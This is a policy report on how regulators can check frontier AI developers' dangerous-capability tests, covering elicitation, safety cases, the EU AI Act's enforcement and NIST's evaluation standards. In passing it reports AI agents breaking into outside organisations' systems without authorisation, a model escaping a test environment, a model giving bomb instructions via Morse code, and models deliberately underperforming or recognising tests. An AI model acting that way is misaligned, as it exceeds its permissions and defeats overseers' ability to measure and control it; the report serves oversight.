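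Developers also suffer some of the consequences of mistakes. A harmful incident could lead to lawsuits, and a rival might embarrass a developer by getting much more out of the developer's model than the developer did. Developers share some of these interests with one another and with governments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls some research on assessing dangerous capabilities an "area of mutual interest".

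These are good reasons to expect developers to find out what their models can do, but weaker reasons to expect them to report everything they find. German banks also had strong commercial reasons to know which borrowers might default. The interest rates they charged suggest that they did know, yet they reported lower risks to the supervisor.

An AI regulator could look for similar mismatches. If a developer advertises its model to security companies as an expert hacker but reports a low score on the hacking test, officials should ask why. They could also ask the developer to run the scaffold from its hacking test on a public coding benchmark. If the model scores 60% with that scaffold but the company advertises 83%, the elicitation in the hacking test was probably poor. The comparison is imperfect because a scaffold can suit hacking but not ordinary programming. Still, it uses the developer's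 interest in high scores to check its safety tests.

### Telling haste from intent

None of this evidence shows that an AI developer has deliberately weakened a test of a dangerous ability. A low score can also come from a rushed team, a broken tool or limits in what anyone knows about testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release. The developer could have missed this without hiding anything, since few testers would think to try Morse code.

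Consistent underestimates of an AI model's risk are weak evidence that the developer intended them. Almost every mistake in elicitation lowers the model's score, so a completely honest team with too little time will also tend to make its model look safer than it is. A rushed bank, by contrast, might overestimate a borrower's risk as easily as underestimate it, so consistent underestimates there are suspicious.

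The method Behn and colleagues used would be more informative. Officials could compare how hard a developer works on tests that might delay a release with how hard it works on similar tests with no consequences. If it allows 50 million tokens per attempt in a product demonstration but 2 million in the hacking test, a shortage of time or skill is less likely to explain the low limit. Officials could also look for scores that cluster just below the threshold, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat. But the few frontier developers each release only a few models a year, so it could take years to tell such a pattern from chance.

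Haste and concealment call for different remedies. A rushed team needs more time and staff, and a legal minimum testing period would keep a careful developer from falling behind a faster rival. A team that is hiding something could use the extra weeks to hide it better, so surprise rechecks and penalties would be more useful. The distinction matters most when the developer's safety case (its structured argument that the model is safe enough to release) depends on the model being unable to do harm.

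Penalties could backfire if officials applied them to honest mistakes. A developer that expected a fine whenever someone later got better performance from its model than its own tests had shown might run fewer tests or keep fewer records. It would be safer to penalise developers for unexplained departures from a method they had declared in advance. Officials could establish these from the test logs, without having to prove intent.

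## How much of a test method the law should fix

Before officials can penalise a developer for departing from a test method, someone has to decide how much of that method the developer may choose. A law is principle-based if it states a goal and leaves the method to the firm, and rule-based if it prescribes the method. Most laws fall between the two.

### One duty at three levels of detail

A legislature could write the duty to run the hacking test in any of these ways (the numbers are invented):

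| Level | What the law says | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Use adequate methods to find out whether the model could break into a company's network on its own. | Nearly everything |
| In between | Test a version that does not refuse, with the tools and budget of a well-funded criminal gang. Make enough attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success that comes once in 20 tries. Send the logs to the regulator. | Tasks, prompts, scaffold and token limit |
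| Rule | Run the regulator's 100 simulated networks in ReAct, with 20 attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt. Do not release a model that obtains the file in 14% of attempts or more. | Almost nothing |

If the law required only that test methods be adequate, a developer that allowed one attempt and 2 million tokens could argue that it had complied, and officials would have to show that its methods were inadequate. If the law set minimum numbers of attempts and tokens, officials could check compliance in minutes. But a developer could meet those minimums while knowing that its model did far better with another scaffold.

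A middle option sets a goal that determines the number of attempts. If a model succeeds once in 20 tries on average, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is 0.95^n, which drops below 5% at 59 attempts. Officials can check for 59 attempts as easily as for any other number, and the number doesn't depend on which scaffold developers currently use. A standard like the "budget of a well-funded criminal gang" is vaguer, and someone will have to interpret it.

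*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should begin mainly with principles. It recommends that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, perhaps with some officials permanently in developers' offices, and that governments urgently build up expertise. It adds that the law should probably become more rule-based as good practice emerges.

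Schuett and colleagues examine nine safety practices and recommend that the level of detail in the law vary between them. Rules on reporting to the government should be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to hold back. Rules on security should be moderately specific, since national security agencies already know a lot about it. Rules on evaluation should stay abstract. The law might name the kinds of ability to test, require independent third parties and say that results should inform release decisions, but it should not go much further. Schuett and colleagues extend this advice to voluntary standards, including NIST's guidance.

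The reasons given for keeping evaluation requirements abstract are mostly about elicitation. Elicitation techniques change quickly, the best ones differ between models, and developers know which ones work on their own models. These are good reasons not to prescribe a scaffold, but they have little bearing on whether a developer should have to report its token limit. The argument for specific reporting rules applies to test reports as well.

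It is harder to decide whether the law should fix thresholds. Schuett and colleagues point out that attempts to set them are at an early stage and that experts disagree about which safeguards a given ability calls for. That is a reason to revise thresholds often, but experts would still disagree if companies set them instead.

### Seven assumptions, two years later

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice, some of which have held up better than others. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some of them are wrong.

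| Assumption in 2024 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true |
| Many safety practices are new | Less true of hacking tests than of tests for loss of control |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Weaker, since UK AISI, METR and others now do much of the published work on elicitation |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true |
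| Regulators lack expertise and information | True of the EU AI Office; UK AISI has expertise but is not a regulator |
| Regulators judge a company's practice better than they write detailed rules | Doubtful for elicitation |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Truer than before, given how much richer they are |

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that developers' conflict of interest doesn't clearly favour either approach. A government that distrusts developers may want strict rules, but those developers are also likely to game them, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

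Much more depends on whether regulators are better at judging practice than at writing rules. Schuett and colleagues think judging is significantly easier than writing rules, and that regulators can ask independent experts when they need help. This is often right, since an official who has never fine-tuned a model can still notice that a report leaves out the token limit or that the developer allowed only one attempt.

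Poor elicitation is harder to spot on paper, because the fault is usually a technique that the testers didn't try. Google's researchers found how weak Meta's hacking test was by rerunning it with better techniques. German supervisors examined and approved the banks' risk models, yet the estimates were far too low. In Gujarat, only engineers with their own instruments caught the false readings. The assumption is therefore plausible for a regulator that can repeat part of a test, but much less plausible for one that can only read about it.

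Under a principle, officials also need expertise every time a developer releases a model, whereas under a rule they need it only when writing or revising the rule. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If examining a model for a single threat takes a dozen people, the upper end of what Stein and colleagues assume, the whole unit could examine only one model for three threats at a time.

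Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation took the opposite approach. It started with concrete rules, which the regulator's in-house experts wrote, and later moved towards principles. They don't think AI is ready for this approach, because it would require established safety measures and people outside the companies who could improve them. For hacking tests, both conditions are closer to being met than they were in 2024.

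### Safety cases and the burden of proof

If the law sets only a principle, officials need some way to tell whether a developer has met it. One option is to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts, which for the hacking test might be:

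- **Objective:** the model will not enable a criminal gang to break into an ordinary company's network.
- **Argument:** the model lacks the ability, even with good tools and plenty of attempts.
- **Evidence:** the test results, the logs and an outside team's attempt to beat the score.
- **Scope:** the model runs only on the developer's servers, and the case expires when scaffolds improve by more than a stated margin.

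In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompts. Once actual improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. A fixed test has no such condition, so a pass can still count long after someone finds a better way to use the model.

The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. This greatly changes how officials read a test result. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at the hacking test. If officials have to prove danger, the result gives them no evidence. But if the developer has to prove safety, 20 failures are rather weak evidence, because a model with a 14% chance of success per attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 1%, the developer would need 299 failures in a row, and even those would cover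 only the scaffold and token limit used in the test.

Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics of the older system of design rules said that firms following the rules had little reason to examine the safety of the whole plant. Buhl and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

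Buhl and colleagues (2024) list six conditions under which a regulator should prefer safety cases to detailed rules: experts can't say which actions would make the system safe; rules are slow to change; developers know much more than regulators; the risk is high; few companies fall under the law; and those companies can afford the cost. Most of these conditions fit frontier AI. The paper rated high risk as only "possible" because experts disagreed, but the case for rating the risk as high is stronger now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems.

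Buhl and colleagues also warn that safety cases could leave regulators dependent on the companies. Officials who never have to specify good practice may rely on industry for information about it and develop less expertise of their own. That could prolong the lack of expertise that was one of the reasons for choosing safety cases. A government that adopts them as a temporary measure while it learns could still have learned very little ten years later.

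Rules can also be captured, since companies can lobby the people who write them. But rules are usually short and public, so outsiders can see when they are weak. A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, some of them confidential, and outsiders may struggle to tell a careful reviewer from a lenient one. Buhl and colleagues suggest publishing guidance on how reviewers decide, and explaining individual decisions.

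They consider a capable reviewer one of the most important conditions for success, citing among other evidence Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. A new review body could begin by giving advice and gain the power to decide later. It could also ask a third party to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, to help counter confirmation bias. Their suggestion that reviewers reproduce selected evaluations is probably the best protection against dependence on developers. An official who has to get a model working on a dozen simulated networks will learn things about elicitation that they couldn't learn from reading a safety case.

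Such reviews can also inform the rules. Buhl and colleagues propose using safety cases at the frontier to learn what works, then writing those lessons into precise rules for later models of similar ability. Companies a year or two behind would follow a checklist, while frontier developers would keep the flexibility of safety cases.

However, developers won't be able to keep arguing that their models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities. UK AISI has already found models that succeed almost every time on its longest hacking tasks. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse the ability, and Buhl and colleagues found that the methods for supporting these arguments are much less developed than those for showing inability.

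### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

A safety case can be long and persuasive but leave its weakest step unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish a list of the assumptions behind each evaluation, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

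For an existing model they identify three main assumptions: that the developer has considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the real danger, and that the elicitation was adequate. Predicting the dangers of future models takes further assumptions, for example that a harmless early version of an ability will show up well before the harmful one. A declaration for the hacking test might contain:

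| Assumption | What the developer declares | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| The threats are complete | A gang would start from a stolen account or a flaw in public software, and we tested both. | Security specialists name another way in. |
| The tasks are a good stand-in | A model that cannot copy the file from our simulated network could not do so on a real one. | Real networks offer a shortcut that the simulation lacks. |
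| The elicitation was adequate | A gang with $100,000 and public tools could not beat our score. We removed refusals, fine-tuned on correct examples and tried three scaffolds. | The score was still rising at the token limit, or an outsider beats it. |
| The next model will give warning | Models will manage small networks before large ones, and we test each time training computation doubles. | Both abilities appear between two tests. |

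The declaration on elicitation is the most useful to a regulator, because it turns a vague duty to test well into a claim that someone can refute. On UK AISI's hacking puzzles, for example, every model was still improving when it reached the token limit. A developer with results like these could not honestly declare that it had found its model's full ability, only that the attackers it had in mind could not afford more tokens.

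Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to show that their elicitation is adequate when the danger is a human attacker, because testers can use and fine-tune a version without safeguards, while the attacker gets only a monitored public product. If the danger is a model acting on its own, testers have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and nobody knows how to show that they have. The model might even be underperforming on purpose.

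In the most contentious part of their proposal, Barnett and Thiergart would have the law stop development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They also say that many of these assumptions can't be well justified at present, so the law, taken literally, would halt much of frontier AI development. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature should do it openly rather than through a paperwork requirement.

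A milder version would still be worth having. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers should run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions, but shouldn't then use the results to argue that a model is safe. A regulator could enforce only that restriction. A developer that couldn't justify its elicitation could not rely on a low hacking score, and would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for a model that could hack.

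### The EU's middle course

The EU put a principle in the law and most of the detail in a voluntary Code of Practice. Article 55 of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation without defining the term. Nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop the code, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can also comply in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, so the code works as a recommended route.

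The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) says that signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), this means that developers must minimise under-elicitation, guard against deception by the model, and match both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. The code mentions computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as things to adjust, but sets no minimum for any of them.

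The code treats staff and resources in a similar way. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger, and they must have adequate computing, staff and engineering support. Time is the only resource for which the code gives a number, describing 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the code into company policy. The imaginary developer runs light tests whenever effective training computation doubles, after each later stage of training, and before it gives the model new tools. It carries out a full assessment before release and, with some exceptions, every six months for its most capable model.

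METR's example also shows how much the code leaves open. The code does not prescribe the risk tiers, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. METR suggests a tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. A developer could choose 40 hours instead. Even with the same tier, results could differ depending on how many tokens a model can use. If the tier were eight hours at an 80% success rate, the best models in UK AISI's estimates would fall short with 2.5 million tokens and pass with 50 million.

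The drafters deliberately moved away from numbers. In the third draft, published in March 2025 (European Commission, 2025), they included no key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final code. Instead, they made the reporting commitments more precise, much as Schuett and colleagues would have advised.

A duty to follow the state of the art has the advantage of updating itself. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the old one may no longer be enough. But officials can enforce the duty only if they know what the state of the art is, and many of the people who know work for developers.

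### The first months of enforcement

Since its powers began in August 2026, the EU AI Office has mostly asked AI developers for information. Its first requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

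Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office questioned the two companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

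*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments. It also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter urges EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission's questions followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories say that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

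Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, makes the related criticism that the Office has to enforce the law partly against developers' own criteria, which are hard to compare, and that developers don't have to identify decisions such as when to stop testing as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices that would make them visible without dictating them. This would fit well with declared assumptions, since a common list would make developers' declarations easier to compare.

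The Act may also miss some of the most dangerous tests. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model that breaks out of a test environment may be one its developer never meant to sell. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, say that a model's life begins with its main training run and that risk assessment must continue throughout. That reading helps with models that eventually go on sale, but it is less clear whether it applies to a model that stays inside the company.

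It is still early, and a regulator that starts by asking questions is not necessarily weak. But a request for information only checks the developer's paperwork. Nobody will know whether "state-of-the-art elicitation" is an enforceable standard until the Office tells a developer that its elicitation fell short and the developer disputes it.

### Methods that go out of date within months

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic opposed detailed rules, arguing that evaluation methods "become outdated within months". It proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and, for each model, a summary of its tests and results. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal.

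Anthropic has an obvious interest in light regulation, but it is right that evaluation methods quickly become outdated. Tests run under a token limit set in early 2025 would now miss much of what models can do.

Anthropic's alternative has a serious gap, though, because a developer that writes a weak framework, follows it and truthfully reports doing so would break no rule. Officials also couldn't easily compare companies. If one reports 10% on its own hacking test with 2 million tokens and another reports 15% on a different test with 50 million, nobody can tell from those results which model is more dangerous.

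Some parts of a test method also become outdated faster than others. A token limit may last a few months, but a duty to report the limit, keep the logs and commit to an analysis before seeing the results could last for decades. So could a judgement that no model should let a small gang shut down a hospital. Anthropic's objection is a good argument against writing the token limit into a statute, but it hardly applies to those duties or that judgement.

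Lawmakers can write some limits so that they adjust automatically. The law could require developers to spend as much on each attempt as the attacker in question would, instead of fixing the limit at 50 million tokens. At UK AISI's price of about $10 for 50 million tokens, a gang willing to spend $100 per attempt could use 500 million, and if the price halved, the limit would double. Officials would still have to decide how much the gang could afford, but governments know more about criminals than AI companies do.

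A regulator could also get comparable results by having every developer run one shared test in a fixed configuration, in addition to its own best effort. The shared test would put all models on the same scale, even if it understated what they can do. The developer's own test, which would have to meet a minimum that officials set, would show how much more it could get out of its model. In the delegation example, setting such a minimum works better than giving the developer free choice. The extra computing cost would be modest at current prices.

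Someone would have to keep the shared test current. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024), a RAND working paper, proposes a standing group of independent researchers to maintain the EU's evaluation standards. The group could sit within the AI Act's scientific panel, which already has the task of helping to develop evaluation methods. It would judge tests by whether their results are sound, hold outside the test and can be reproduced, and whether others can easily run the tests on their own systems. None of these criteria specifies a scaffold or a token limit, so they could go into law without quickly becoming outdated.

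Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back better methods. The danger is greatest when the standard is also a safe harbour, meaning that a developer who meets it has done enough to satisfy the law. If the standard is only a minimum and developers still have a general duty to test well, updating it late makes the shared scores less informative but does not excuse developers from testing beyond it.

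## What NIST can standardise without inside knowledge of a model

A shared test needs an organisation to maintain it, and NIST is an obvious candidate in the United States. Because NIST doesn't train frontier models, it can contribute most to the parts of a test method that stay the same across models.

In its plans for a working group on biological evaluations, NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, separates the configuration of the system under test from the test procedure. The configuration includes the model and its prompts, scaffold, tools and safeguards. The procedure covers the tasks, scoring and baseline for comparison, as well as the testers' access and resources for elicitation.

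Elicitation therefore belongs partly to each. A standard for the hacking test could call for $100,000 of elicitation work without naming the scaffold. The other parts of the method are easier to place:

| Part of the method | How much it depends on the model | What NIST could standardise |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Not at all | What counts as an attempt, a success or an evaluation |
| Statistics | Very little | How to calculate a margin of error |
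| Reporting | Very little | Which settings and results testers disclose |
| Sealed data | Very little | Who holds the test tasks and who may see them |
| Scoring | Somewhat, because models find different ways to cheat | The same criteria for success for every model |
| Elicitation | Heavily | The effort testers make and the records they keep |

### A standard that leaves the methods open

In March 2025 NIST announced a project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it would hand over to private standards bodies. The two pilot topics were the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, and the documentation of models and datasets (NIST, 2025).

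NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the testing standard proposes definitions of those four terms. Evaluation, the broadest, covers any documented judgement of how far something meets set criteria. Verification checks a system against its specifications, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. A bank might verify that a chatbot answers within two seconds, as the contract requires, and validate that it helps customers.

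Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Running a model on 100 simulated networks in a fixed scaffold would count as testing. An engineer who reads the transcripts and changes the scaffold after each failure is probably doing evaluation in the broader sense, because nobody could have specified those changes in advance.

NIST's standard would help organisations set objectives, turn them into requirements and choose suitable methods. An appendix would summarise many current methods. NIST does not plan to prescribe particular ones because, as it explains in the outline, the field is "developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point".

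NIST also observes that a developer knows its model well but seldom knows how resellers and customers will use it, while customers know their own needs but lack the developer's technical insight. This is a reason not to leave the whole evaluation method to the developer, even an honest one.

NIST would have no more influence over the final text than a typical contributor. It plans to submit its draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft as a new project, a subcommittee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, can take it up. The members then negotiate the text by consensus. NIST does not expect to maintain the document.

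An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A token limit would be obsolete by then, but a definition of "validation" probably wouldn't be. The process therefore works well for vocabulary but is too slow for elicitation. It also gives companies a say in the wording, and large companies can usually send more people to committee meetings than civil society groups can.

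NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 and said it would publish a full draft for further comment. In August 2026 it released a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The method should help a hospital choose between two chatbots, but it does much less to solve the public's problem with frontier developers, who already design their own tests.

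### AI 800-2 and its advice on elicitation

NIST went into more detail in AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which software can grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents. Its three sections cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

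CAISI based the practices partly on its experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations. Even a general guide like this therefore draws partly on knowledge from inside the industry, though readers can follow it without access to a particular model.

AI 800-2 calls elicitation "performance optimisation". In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the January draft of AI 800-2 and gives more specific advice on elicitation. It represents work by government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK. It still cites the draft rather than a final version.

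The Network recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, but not necessarily using the same prompts. Testers learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that works badly on it, so they can adjust the prompts and settings, provided they record what they changed, why, and how the score moved.

They should also divide the test items into separate sets, with perhaps two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The Network describes mixing up these sets as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

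Suppose a tester tries 30 prompts on the same 20 tasks, and the model's real success rate is 50% with every prompt. By luck alone, the best prompt will score about 72% on average. If the tester reports that figure, the model will look much more capable than it is. Running the winning prompt on fresh tasks would bring the expected score back to 50%.

The drawback is that few tasks remain for the final score. The rule would leave only 20 to 30 of 100 simulated networks in the hacking test. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more, so a tester with thousands of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

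Some of the advice still relies on the developer. A cloud provider may accidentally serve a weakened version of a model, and to detect this the Network suggests comparing results on the exploratory items with the developer's published scores. With so few items, the check will catch only very large drops in accuracy. If the developer reports 80% and the weakened version's true accuracy is 60%, that version would still get at least three out of five questions right about 68% of the time.

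The document also excludes several kinds of test that matter for dangerous abilities: attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and tests of agents that use tools over many steps. It mainly covers multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and refers readers to AI 800-2, METR and other sources for agent tests. The hacking test is an agent test, so the Network's detailed advice on elicitation doesn't cover the choice of scaffold, where knowledge of the model is most useful.

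### Objections to the draft

Several groups asked NIST to broaden AI 800-2. A coalition of civil rights and civil society organisations praised NIST's attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and hoped NIST would strengthen and expand it, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed NIST to their work on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters because models with the same average score can behave very differently. One model might break into the same half of a set of simulated networks every time, while another has an even chance of breaking into any of them on each attempt. Both average 50%, but a defender who knows the first model's weaknesses can plan around them, while no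 network is safe from the second.

The Box Commons, a little-known group, asks NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to treat behavioural safety as a separate field of evaluation and to consider how people will use the results for certification and insurance. NIST could write better reporting rules without inside knowledge of a model, and these would help insurers interpret scores. ISED, a Canadian government department, similarly proposes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

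### How to calculate the margin of error

NIST has also published a statistical companion, AI 800-3, which deals with "generalized accuracy", or how well a model would do on all questions of a certain kind, not only those in the benchmark. How certain a tester can be depends greatly on which of the two they are estimating.

Take the imaginary model from earlier that has a 16% chance of success per attempt on half of all networks and no chance on the rest, for an average of 8%. If testers choose n networks at random and make k attempts on each, the variance of the score is:

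V/n + W/(nk)

V, which measures how much the success rate differs between networks, is 0.0064 here. W, the average variation between attempts on the same network, is 0.0672. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the total. The V term drops out if the claim is only about the networks in the test.

| 2,000 attempts in all | Margin for these networks | Margin for all such networks |
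|---|---|---|
| 100 networks, 20 attempts each | ±1.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 20 networks, 100 attempts each | ±1.1 points | ±3.7 points |

Both designs have the same number of attempts, but the one with fewer networks leaves nearly twice as much uncertainty about networks outside the test. A government usually cares about those networks, so it should normally pay for more networks in the test before it pays for more attempts on each.

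NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models for this kind of analysis. These statistical models separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is. NIST tried them on results from 22 frontier AI models on three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

None of this corrects for weak elicitation. If a poor scaffold halves a model's success rate from 8% to 4%, more attempts and better statistics will only give a more precise estimate of 4%.

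### What evaluators agree on

A consensus standard can include only what people are willing to agree on. A Delphi survey is one way to find that out. Participants give their opinions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. In 2026, a two-round Delphi survey asked 121 people from academia, industry, auditing and government about evaluation practices.

The survey appears to have been part of Evals-Consensus, a project that had published its first guidance by June. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance followed a public consultation and a Delphi process, and it recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations around the world signed an accompanying statement. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How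 to Fix Them*, David Manheim, the project's head of methodology, discusses unclear reporting, training to the test and models that recognise when they are being tested.

A Delphi survey needs a list of practices for people to judge. *Evaluation Cards* describes a review that compiled such a list from more than 50 papers. The reviewers collected any statement that recommended a practice, warned against one or identified a common failure. They described the result as material for a later Delphi process, not as a finished standard.

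The organisers registered their protocol in advance, which makes it harder to change the threshold for consensus after seeing the answers. But the AI Evaluation Digest also invited readers to volunteer, so the participants may have been keener on shared practices than evaluators in general.

An overall majority can also hide a split between professions. Suppose 20 of the 121 participants were auditors and consensus required 75% of the participants, or 91 people (both the number of auditors and the rule are invented). A practice could pass with 101 votes even if every auditor rejected it. A standards body would need to see each group's answers, because the people who have to check a developer's claims may object for reasons the developers don't share.

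Governments have found it easier to agree on some parts of the method than on others. It is easier to agree that testers should disclose their token limit than to agree on what the limit should be. The international network published its own list of key practices and open questions in February 2026. Its members agreed on the need for clear objectives and transparent reporting, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists priorities in elicitation and report templates among the open questions.

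### The AI Technology Evaluation programme, step by step

Guidance leaves the developer or another tester in charge of the test. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that takes over that job, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It tests models on blind data, which developers have not seen. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes the process:

1. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others can't access, together with a task to perform on it. In the early phases NIST selects datasets that promise to be useful and easy to add.
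2. A model provider volunteers a model and accepts the programme's rules. The model has to work with NIST's software interface.
3. NIST tests the models in the order they arrive, in a closed environment, with the same data and metrics for every model.
4. NIST publishes the name of each eligible model with its scores and their uncertainty, and the dataset, task and metric behind them.

NIST's *AITE Overview* states that the agency will post the results of all submitted systems with the names of the organisations that submitted them, so a company can't enter a model and hide a poor result. According to its *FAQs*, NIST will treat the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that is not secret.

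The first three tests give a model text and images and ask for an answer in text:

| Subject | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between the model's answers and the correct ones, so large mistakes count heavily. A detection cost function weighs missed events against false alarms, usually in this form:

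cost = (cost of a miss × share of images with an event × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × share without an event × false alarm rate)

Suppose 1% of images show an emergency. One model misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. A second misses only 2% but raises false alarms on 10%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the second model does less harm, averaging about 0.12 per image against 0.15, where one false alarm counts as 1. If a miss is only 10 times as harmful, the first does less, with 0.06 against 0.10. Even on blind data, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed fire. That is a decision for the public, and a fire service probably has more to contribute to it than either NIST or a model's developer.

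The programme is still very small. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, it launched with three tests and results from a single model, and the evaluation period began in August. NIST plans to expand over four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. It warns against expecting a score on a current task to carry over to new tasks and data.

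AITE could not simply add the hacking test, because the model would need tools and a live network to attack, whereas the current tasks require only an answer for each image. Some tests for weapons would also contain classified information, but NIST plans to provide security only for unclassified data.

Closed models pose another difficulty. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, the test tasks have to pass through those servers, where the developer can see them. If NIST runs the model instead, the developer has to trust the agency with some of its most valuable files. NIST could reduce the first problem by replacing tasks after each use, but good tasks are expensive to make.

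### The precedent of face recognition

NIST has long tested companies' technology. A draft NIST paper mentions work on speech, language processing, computer vision, robotics and biometrics. The closest precedent for AITE is NIST's face recognition programme, which began as the Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000.

A company packages its face recognition algorithm as software with a standard interface. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the company doesn't have. NIST measures how often the algorithm wrongly matches photographs of two different people and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person, and publishes both error rates under the company's name.

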